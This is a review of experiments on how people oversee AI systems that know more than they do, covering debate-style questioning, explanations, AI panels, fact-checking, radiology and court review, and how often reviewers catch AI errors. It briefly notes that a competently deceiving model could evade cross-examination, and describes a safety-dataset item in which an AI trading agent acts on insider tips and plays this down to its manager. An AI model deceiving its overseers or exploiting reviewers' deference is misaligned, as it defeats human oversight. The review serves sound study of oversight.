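Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, made sure that the AI was sometimes wrong. They studied scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose these topics so that most participants would know little about them when judging the AI's answers.

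Before the experiment, the researchers asked the model every question and recorded its answers. They then gave each participant three questions the model had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. For each question, they stated how likely they thought each option was, asked the model about it for as long as they liked, and then stated their probabilities again. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question.

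Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. Recchia and colleagues also report that participants gave 72 right answers where the model's recorded answer was wrong. From this we can estimate roughly how often participants were right when the model was right and when it was wrong.

| | Model's recorded answer right | Model's recorded answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
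| Questions | 576 | 192 |
| Participants' final answer right | about 82% | 37.5% |
| Average move towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.51 | 0.80 |

Participants avoided 72 of the model's 192 errors, but their final answers were wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly. They would have done better by accepting all of its recorded answers.

A move of 1.51 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% for the model's answer to 82%, and a move of 0.80 raises it to 69%. Someone who knew that the model was right 75% of the time, and could learn nothing else from it, should move by ln 3, or about 1.10, in every case. The participants moved further than that when the model was right and less far when it was wrong, so they had some discernment. But on average they still moved towards the wrong answers, and someone who had recognised those answers as wrong would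 have moved away from them.

The rise in accuracy partly reflects the scoring. An answer counted as right only if the participant gave the correct option more than 50%, so someone who started at exactly 50% was scored as wrong and could gain accuracy just by picking a side. The log-odds don't have this problem, and they also moved clearly towards the correct answers.

The researchers read the conversations behind the 72 avoided errors. In 20, the model supported the correct answer this time, so the participant had no error to catch. Another 12 came from slips, outside help, prior knowledge or luck. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. By this count, questioning the model led people to reject a wrong answer in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

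This method may work less well on better models, because a questioner will find no contradictions if a model has a consistent but mistaken view or deceives competently. Recchia and colleagues make this point themselves, and it seems to me a more serious limit on the result than the sample size.

### Showing the case for both sides

Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model before they questioned it, one for each option. Reading both sides is a standard remedy for confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. Participants who read both arguments moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for the others. They were also more accurate when the model's recorded answer was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis.

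Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the planned test showed no significant benefit. The planned test of discernment, which measured whether the arguments widened the gap between movement towards right answers and movement towards wrong ones, also showed no significant effect. So the arguments may mainly have made people more cautious. People who read them stated less accurate probabilities, because they were less sure of the model's answers, most of which were right. The arguments could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than doubting a right one.

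The researchers also told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about incentives, because the bonus depended on whether another AI could improve by at least ten percentage points when it imitated the participant's way of asking questions, not on the participant's own answers. Nobody earned it, though one person's long conversations raised the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

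### Twenty minutes of online research

Participants in the first study could not look anything up. In the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The topics were similar, and GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers gave a probability before seeing the AI's answer, another after reading it, and a third after their research. The second probability separates the effect of the AI's answer from that of the research.

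On average, people became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in the second wave of the study, whose instructions offered $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. That is plausible, but the questions were difficult, and the same web pages might have misled someone who hadn't seen the AI's answer. Randomising which answer the AI gave would separate the two explanations. If people researching the same question became more confident in whichever answer they had seen, the evidence for confirmation bias would be much stronger.

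Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. When the AI was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer equally, but when it was right, the people with the list moved less. The list seems to have made them less inclined to accept right answers without helping them reject wrong ones. The quality of the questions may explain this, since experts thought that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

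Ten more people did the research with no AI help and also averaged 73%. They were not part of the randomised comparison, and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so the average could easily be off by eight or nine points. Still, the other two groups had both the AI's answer and the research, and the research alone may have been enough to reach their final accuracy. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen the AI's answers.

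### An earlier success and its reanalysis

The results were disappointing partly because an earlier experiment had gone well. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant built by Anthropic. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other was about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read. People using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the AI alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Most of the experiments described so far did not find this kind of complementarity.

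The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions each. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best unaided performer from each of the two tasks, because both outscored the AI on their own. The exclusion makes sense for studying how people supervise an AI that knows more than they do, but it leaves only four people per task.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, participants who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. A replication by the original researchers showed a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. If participants had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the AI, one might expect those who ended up right to have sent more messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have used a simpler strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise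 deferring to the AI.

An invented example shows how this strategy can produce complementarity. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and an AI gets 60% right, both on those 30 and on the other 70. The person answers the 30 and copies the AI on the rest, which gives 30 + 42 = 72 right answers. That is more than either would get alone, although the person never found a mistake by examining the AI's reasoning. The person would no longer improve the result if a later AI also knew all 30 of those answers.

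The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants did this. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped. The tests also treat about 400 conversations as independent, although they came from only four people. On the short stories, the number of messages made no significant difference, so the explanation may not account for the second half of the original result. Still, the reanalysis gives a good reason not to treat complementarity as proof that people can detect an AI's errors.

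All of these models are old. The assistant in the original experiment dates from 2022. According to the methods section, participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, although the paper elsewhere names GPT-4. Their second study used GPT-4 from June 2023. Current models would probably answer many more of the questions correctly, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The findings about how people treat an AI that is right three times in four may last longer, because the researchers set that rate by choosing the questions. But a stronger model's mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

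### Explanations that persuade in both directions

People might catch more mistakes if the AI explained its reasoning. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged up to 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw which facts about the student had most influenced it, shown as a bar chart, a written text or highlighting in the data table.

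Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's answers, slightly below the AI's own 73%. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. These rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.36, close to the 0.43 implied by the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. Participants switched in 43% of all disagreements, and switching at that rate regardless of whether the AI was right would have produced roughly half of the gain.

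| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Written explanation, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Written explanations were very persuasive to people with no experience of AI, but almost equally so whether the AI was right or wrong. Experienced participants seem to have used these explanations better, but with bar charts they changed their answers more often when the AI was wrong.

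These subgroup figures are rough. Each participant saw at most four wrong predictions, and the last column counts only those that contradicted a correct first answer. Spillner and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They collected the data in two rounds with different AI systems. For the first round, which covered highlighting and no explanation, they chose the predictions themselves. For the second, which covered texts and bar charts, they used a real model. Differences between text and no explanation, for example, could therefore reflect the AI system as well as the explanation format.

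To check that participants were paying attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling them to choose the wrong option. Among those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Participants were still about as accurate as people in an earlier laboratory study, and those who answered quickly did no worse than those who took their time. These results cast doubt on the researchers' first interpretation, that hardly anyone had taken the task seriously.

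The hidden instruction appeared with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. In general, when the AI agreed with participants, they spent only about half as long on their second answer and switched to the opposite answer in fewer than 1% of cases. Agreement therefore seems to make people less likely to look for a mistake they share with the AI.

Longer AI analyses can also persuade people of wrong answers. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) counts a change from wrong to right as helpful and a change from right to wrong as harmful. Participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis, but every model tested except one also caused a non-trivial amount of harm. Some participants may have changed their answers because the analysis emphasised one striking detail or made overlooking a bad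 outcome seem especially serious.

### When several AIs agree

Agreement among several AIs has a similar effect on people. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, some participants saw predictions from three AI models, each with a short explanation. Sometimes all three agreed, and sometimes they split two to one. The table shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

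| Task | All agree, and are right | All agree, and are wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Second date | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

A unanimous panel made people far more likely to switch in all three tasks, whether it was right or wrong. Giving unanimous advice more weight was sensible, because the models were right more often when they all agreed. But participants seem to have relied on the agreement itself rather than on anything in the explanations that could have revealed when the whole panel was wrong. Many people saw only a few unanimous wrong answers, so the figures in that column are imprecise, and the higher switch rates for wrong advice in two of the tasks may be due to chance.

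In two of the tasks, participants made better final decisions with three AIs than with one. In the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five AIs did not significantly improve decisions over one in any task. When the five AIs split three to two, participants became less confident and their accuracy did not improve, perhaps because a narrow majority gave them little information.

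Another 88 people saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. This made no significant difference to accuracy or to any measure of reliance. All of the models were decision trees built from the same training data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent advisors would be, and participants had no easy way to know that.

### Planted errors in ratings of teaching videos

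Most of these tasks have a fixed right answer, but reviewers often have to judge quality. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated every video alone. They then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each aspect, stated how much they agreed with it, and could revise their own rating.

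The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. In the analysis of 26 such errors, raters clearly disagreed with the planted score 44% of the time, compared with 10% for scores that were about right. Larger errors were easier to notice, with raters flagging 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

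Raters seldom changed their own ratings, revising 17% of them when the AI's score was about right and 21% when it was a planted error. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. For planted errors, however, keeping the rating is usually correct, because someone who rated a video before seeing the AI's score, and then notices that the score is wrong, has no reason to revise. The results don't show whether raters would have resisted these scores without first making their own rating, which is probably closer to how an organisation would use such a system.

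On the scores that the researchers had not changed, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's output. This comparison favours the AI, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read its comments. The improvement shrinks from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the reference scores are based only on the raters' first ratings. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they had no second-look group. The raters also agreed with each other more afterwards, but that would happen even with a mediocre AI if everyone moved towards the same score.

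The AI did find some things the raters had missed. For example, it pointed out that one video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. Such a rater can learn from the AI when it is right but is unlikely to notice when it makes a similar mistake.

### What remains when the AI is gone

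All these experiments measure the final answer while the AI's output is still available. Working with an AI could also change how people judge cases later, without it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports testing this with 300 people who had no medical training. They looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature form that can be a sign of cancer.

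Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each one instead of the right answer. In the final phase they saw neither. The AI was 94% accurate for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied how it presented its predictions. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

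The main outcome was calibration, meaning how well people's stated probabilities match how often they are right. Participants were far too confident at the start. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities improved, and its average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. According to the paper's model of their answers, cells that this group rated 95% likely to be blasts were blasts about 70% of the time at the start and about 83% at the end.

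These participants had not become noticeably better at telling the cells apart. Accuracy started at around 70% in all three groups and rose by about three or four points in each, with no clear difference between them. Since every group saw the AI, even this small rise may have come from the answers they received in the first phase. Participants who saw the cautious display seem to have learned to claim less certainty in general, not to recognize which cells were difficult.

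The random assignment gives good evidence that the display caused the difference in calibration. But the final test took place in the same session, which averaged about an hour, so it can't show whether the habit would last until the next day. The result, like the drift towards dengue diagnoses among people who worked with a skewed AI, suggests that initial answers given late in a study may already be partly influenced by the AI.

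### Better answers, but few catches

In most of these experiments, people gave better answers after seeing the AI's output, usually because the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also slightly more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice, so the gains did not come only from deferring to the AI. But in the experiments on law and medicine and on student dropout, the average participant would have scored higher by accepting every AI answer.

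The catch rates are more worrying for anyone who relies on review as a safeguard. Participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues avoided 37.5% of the model's errors, in some cases only because the model changed its answer. The raters of teaching videos flagged 44% of planted errors after being warned to verify everything. Both groups had little specialist knowledge of what they were checking, and experts might do considerably better in their own field. The experiment with practising physicians can't show whether they do, because it gave them no known errors to catch.

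## Experiments that compare reviewers with and without AI help

Many experiments use a concurrent design. One group sees the AI's output next to each case, another works without it, and the researchers compare the two groups' scores. The group with AI help doesn't record an answer before seeing the output, so the researchers can't count how often people change their answers. They need another way to find out how people respond to the AI's mistakes.

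The usual solution is to split the cases by whether the AI was right. On the cases the AI got wrong, if people who saw its answers were right less often than people who worked alone, its mistakes probably misled some of those who saw them.

### How an average can hide a fall in the catch rate

Suppose an AI is right in a share p of cases. If people are right in a share q1 of those cases and a share q0 of the others, then

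overall accuracy = p·q1 + (1 − p)·q0.

In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 90% of cases. People working alone get 80% of those cases right and 50% of the cases the AI gets wrong, so their overall accuracy is 72% + 5% = 77%. When they see the AI's output, they get 85% and 5% right, respectively, so their overall accuracy is still 76.5% + 0.5% = 77%. However, they now avoid only 5% of the AI's mistakes, down from 50%.

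As AI systems become more accurate, reviewers' average accuracy becomes a worse measure of how well review works as a safeguard, because a small gain on the cases the AI gets right can offset a larger loss on the cases it gets wrong. In the example, where the AI is right 90% of the time, a one-point gain on the cases it gets right offsets a nine-point loss on the others. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the same gain would offset a 99-point loss.

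### 35,613 judgments on safety-relevant tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that raters would have many AI mistakes to correct.

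Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The candidates appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage raters from defaulting to the model's top answer. A third group worked with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which split each question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

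| Accuracy of the human answer | Unaided | With Sonnet's candidates | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Items Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% | |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |
| Items Gemini got right | about 78% | | about 89% |

With Sonnet's candidates, raters' overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They got about 220 fewer items right where Sonnet was wrong and about 190 more where it was right. With Gemini's subtasks, average accuracy rose by two points, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell by 14 points.

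Shi and colleagues describe what people could add to a model with two measures. *Opportunity* is the share of all items that the human gets right and the model gets wrong, and *risk* is the share that the model gets right and the human gets wrong. For unaided raters and Sonnet, opportunity was 12.7% and risk was 15.5%. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%, so someone who always sided with whichever was right would have scored 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

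The figures imply that the opportunity was only about 7% when raters could see Sonnet's candidates, which lowers that ceiling to about 72%. The aided raters were about as accurate as the unaided ones but much less useful as a check on Sonnet, because more of their mistakes matched Sonnet's.

Even the larger opportunity was hard to use. The researchers tried many rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, the best rule for each scored on average 0.3 points lower than the human or the AI, whichever did better.

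### What the raters saw

The averages also combine very different tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias and fairness. On a set of factual questions, Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points. The assistant had no web search for those questions, while unaided raters may have looked up the answers. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, raters were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates, and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

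Showing several candidates was meant to help people notice when the model's first choice was wrong, but it rarely did. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer 11% of the time in the deception task and 16% in the reply-preference task. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. Raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. More likely, they found Sonnet's reasons persuasive or misjudged the case in the same way the model did.

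In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving an insider's tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted directly on them. According to the reference answer, the message was not deceptive because it disclosed the tips. All three unaided raters agreed. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called the message deceptive, and they were less confident than the unaided raters.

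### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not identify the causal effect of AI help. They ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. For example, only 11 people gave the unaided answers on household robots, compared with 21 and 43 in the other two conditions.

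A difference in skill would not easily explain the main pattern, though. Less able raters should do worse on all items, but the aided raters did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as they would if the AI's answers were influencing them. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

The reference answers are also less definitive in some datasets than in others. In the reply-preference task, which supplied 800 of the items, the correct answer was whichever reply the original user preferred, and raters didn't see the earlier conversation. A rater who disagreed with that user wasn't necessarily wrong.

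The researchers found and fixed two data problems that could easily occur in other studies. On one dataset, they had about seven unaided answers per question but only about three aided ones. A majority vote of seven is more accurate than a majority vote of three, so unaided people looked better than they were. On another dataset, their software discarded 26% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, and this created most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's subtasks.

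### Evidence without a verdict

Both of these assistants gave people answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI does less harm if it shows only the evidence it found. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini model. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed.

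Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer of several raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues used these 280 sentences for their main test of AI help because they are the ones an organisation would most want people to check.

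The experiment used ten separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

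The full output helped most when the AI was right but did serious harm when it was wrong, so the average gain was small and not statistically significant. (The 45% is implied by the other figures.) Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. People could still use the quotations then, perhaps because quotations can be good even when the AI draws the wrong verdict from them.

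Another group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored such a long text. Arguments for both sides also brought no clear gain in accuracy in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for scoring at least 80%, but it didn't make them any less likely to follow wrong verdicts.

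The result for evidence alone is promising but weaker than it looks. It was the best of nine versions, and its overall advantage over unaided work (P = 0.023) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. The study found no measurable harm, but judging by the precision of its similar comparisons, accuracy on the AI's wrong verdicts could have fallen by about six points without being detected.

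Jain and colleagues also combined AI and human verdicts, using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the majority verdict of evidence-aided raters when it wasn't. This scored 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided raters judged the low-confidence sentences and 87.7% for the AI alone. This is a clear case of complementarity, although the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain. The evidence-aided ratings also came from a later round that was open to earlier participants, so some of the two-point gain over unaided raters may reflect practice.

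### When the raters get better

In a further round, Jain and colleagues found that unaided raters scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing raters search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy, and showing them the full output with the AI's confidence reduced it to 70.0%.

The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, both on this task and on similar work for other teams. That seems likely, but weaker raters may also have dropped out of the pool. In this round too, people could take part in more than one condition, so some in the "unaided" group may already have learned from the AI's searches. With much the same workforce, the same interface no longer helped, and a more directive one had become harmful. An organisation that tests its review process only once, with new staff, may be relying on a result that no longer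 holds.

### Advice that is quick to check

A study of court paperwork had a better outcome, perhaps because the AI's claims were easy to verify. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment. Staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes per case to check whether the request meets more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it entirely and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

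The researchers' assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, judges whether a case meets each requirement and links its answer to highlighted passages in the files, which average 55 pages. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. The students first had 80 minutes of training and could then spend up to ten minutes on each case.

Students averaged about 88% accuracy across seven requirements without the assistant and 94% with it, and those who used it were 26% faster. The assistant alone scored about 93%. Worledge and colleagues point out that students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on most requirements, but the average difference is only about one percentage point, and they haven't shown it to be statistically significant.

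Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The totals below, calculated from the published rates, cover the five requirements on which at least one case was defective.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Sound items wrongly rejected | about 128 | about 70 |

Six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than the original complaint did. For a defendant facing an invalid claim, catches matter more than false alarms, but the evidence on catches is limited. Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they generally got fewer of the items it had wrong right than students working alone. As in the other studies, people sometimes relied on the assistant too much, though here the gains from its right answers clearly outweighed the losses.

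Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly when people can verify the answer directly, which may explain the difference. A reviewer can check a highlighted payment date in seconds instead of searching 55 pages for it, but no highlighted passage can settle whether a message is deceptive.

The study doesn't show how much the assistant would help the court. Experienced attorneys might use it better than students, or they might rely on it more when they have four minutes instead of ten. The students also worked from a checklist, which isn't standard at the court and may have improved their reviews even without AI. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for failing the audited requirements, although six had major defects. Students without AI rejected most cases with such defects. A checklist and more time might therefore provide some of the benefit the court needs.

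The analysis covers 408 reviews, 204 per group, but 66 people reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 792.

### Reasons and lists of alternatives

The form of an AI's explanation should affect how well people can check its conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from scans and a short description. One group had no AI help, and the other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

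| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

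Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. But as the last column shows, radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time whether they saw the reasoning or only a diagnosis, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them reject wrong advice more often than a bare diagnosis did.

Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since it raised GPT-4's number of right diagnoses from 15 to 16. The researchers found no significant effect of step-by-step reasoning when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. But the advantage remained in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so the experiment can't settle whether step-by-step reasoning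 has a benefit beyond more accurate advice.

The 80% for lists is more striking because listing possible diagnoses is standard medical practice, which doctors use to avoid settling on one idea too early. Radiologists who saw a list usually gave its first entry even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so people stop looking for a sixth. This result and the failure of Sonnet's candidate answers are reasons to doubt that showing alternatives makes people more critical.

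However, the 80% includes radiologists who would have made the same wrong diagnosis without AI. Comparing that figure with how often the unaided group gave the same diagnosis would show how much the AI contributed. GPT-4 alone outperformed all four groups, so these radiologists also lost accuracy by rejecting its correct answers.

### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

An older experiment on mammograms is often cited as evidence that even experts follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the experiment. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

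| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they are between readings with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how often the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms wrongly without help. As Sánchez points out, the simulated advice also had far more errors than a real system would make, and nothing depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experienced radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how often.

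An AI can also mislead people by failing to point something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike the mammogram experiment, it also tested readers without AI. A catch rate that counted only wrong alerts would leave out this harm.

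Training may not prevent such effects. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model available. Half of them, chosen at random, received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their reasoning was less accurate than that of the other half. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

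### Right advice that cardiologists rejected

Reviewers can also lose accuracy by trusting an AI too little. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five US cardiologists each read the same 200 heart ultrasounds twice, once with AI help and once without, with a four-week break in between. Half of the scans came from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI had flagged all 100 of these severe cases and 18 of the 50 moderate ones.

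The cardiologists missed 20.6% of severe cases when working alone (103 of 500 readings) and 16.2% with the AI (81 of 500). The AI had flagged every severe case, so in each of those 81 readings a cardiologist failed to act on a correct flag. The main outcome was a score for how well readings separated severe cases from others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.865 to 0.883, which was not a significant change (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.001 to 0.037). Reading time fell by 24%, from about 6 minutes to 4.5.

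In most of the missed cases, the valve was severely narrowed but the pressure difference across it was low, so one of the usual warning signs was missing. A second opinion should be most useful in these cases. Playford and colleagues suggest that long-standing reporting habits are hard to change. They also report a significant improvement among four of the cardiologists, but this is weak evidence because they removed the fifth afterwards for having become less accurate with the AI.

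The order of the readings may have favoured the AI. In the first session, everyone read 100 scans without it before learning what the study was about, and then read 100 with it. Echo IQ, which makes the software, sponsored the study, and several of the researchers work for the company or receive fees from it.

The AI detected every severe case in this study, but in an earlier US validation the same product detected only 82.2% of severe cases. The software applies guideline thresholds for valve area, blood speed and pressure, and the researchers used much the same thresholds to define a severe case, so the AI and the reference answer were likely to agree. This doesn't undermine the finding that cardiologists ignored many flags. But because the AI missed no severe cases, the study can't show whether cardiologists would have noticed one that it missed. A hospital would need to know that before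 letting them spend a quarter less time on each scan.

Participants in the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues had the opposite problem: they followed an AI that had stopped working. It seems that general advice to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would not suit both groups.

### When people can edit the output

In many jobs, reviewers can adjust an AI's output instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. Sele and Chugunova tested the effects of allowing such adjustments in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024). People were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations if they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate.

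Letting people adjust the recommendations may still be worthwhile if they would otherwise refuse to use the algorithm. But their willingness to use it is not evidence that their adjustments improve the recommendations.

The subtask method that Shi and colleagues tested was also a form of editing. Gemini was supposed to fill in the parts of a question where its confidence was high and leave the rest to the rater. But on a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly looked over its answers instead of contributing their own knowledge.

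Splitting up a question can also introduce mistakes that the AI would not have made alone. In one item, raters had to identify a Danish film director from the birth years of two other people. Gemini's final answer was right, but the three raters didn't see it. Each saw a different filled-in fact as a starting point, and each named a different wrong director.

### What happens across many experiments

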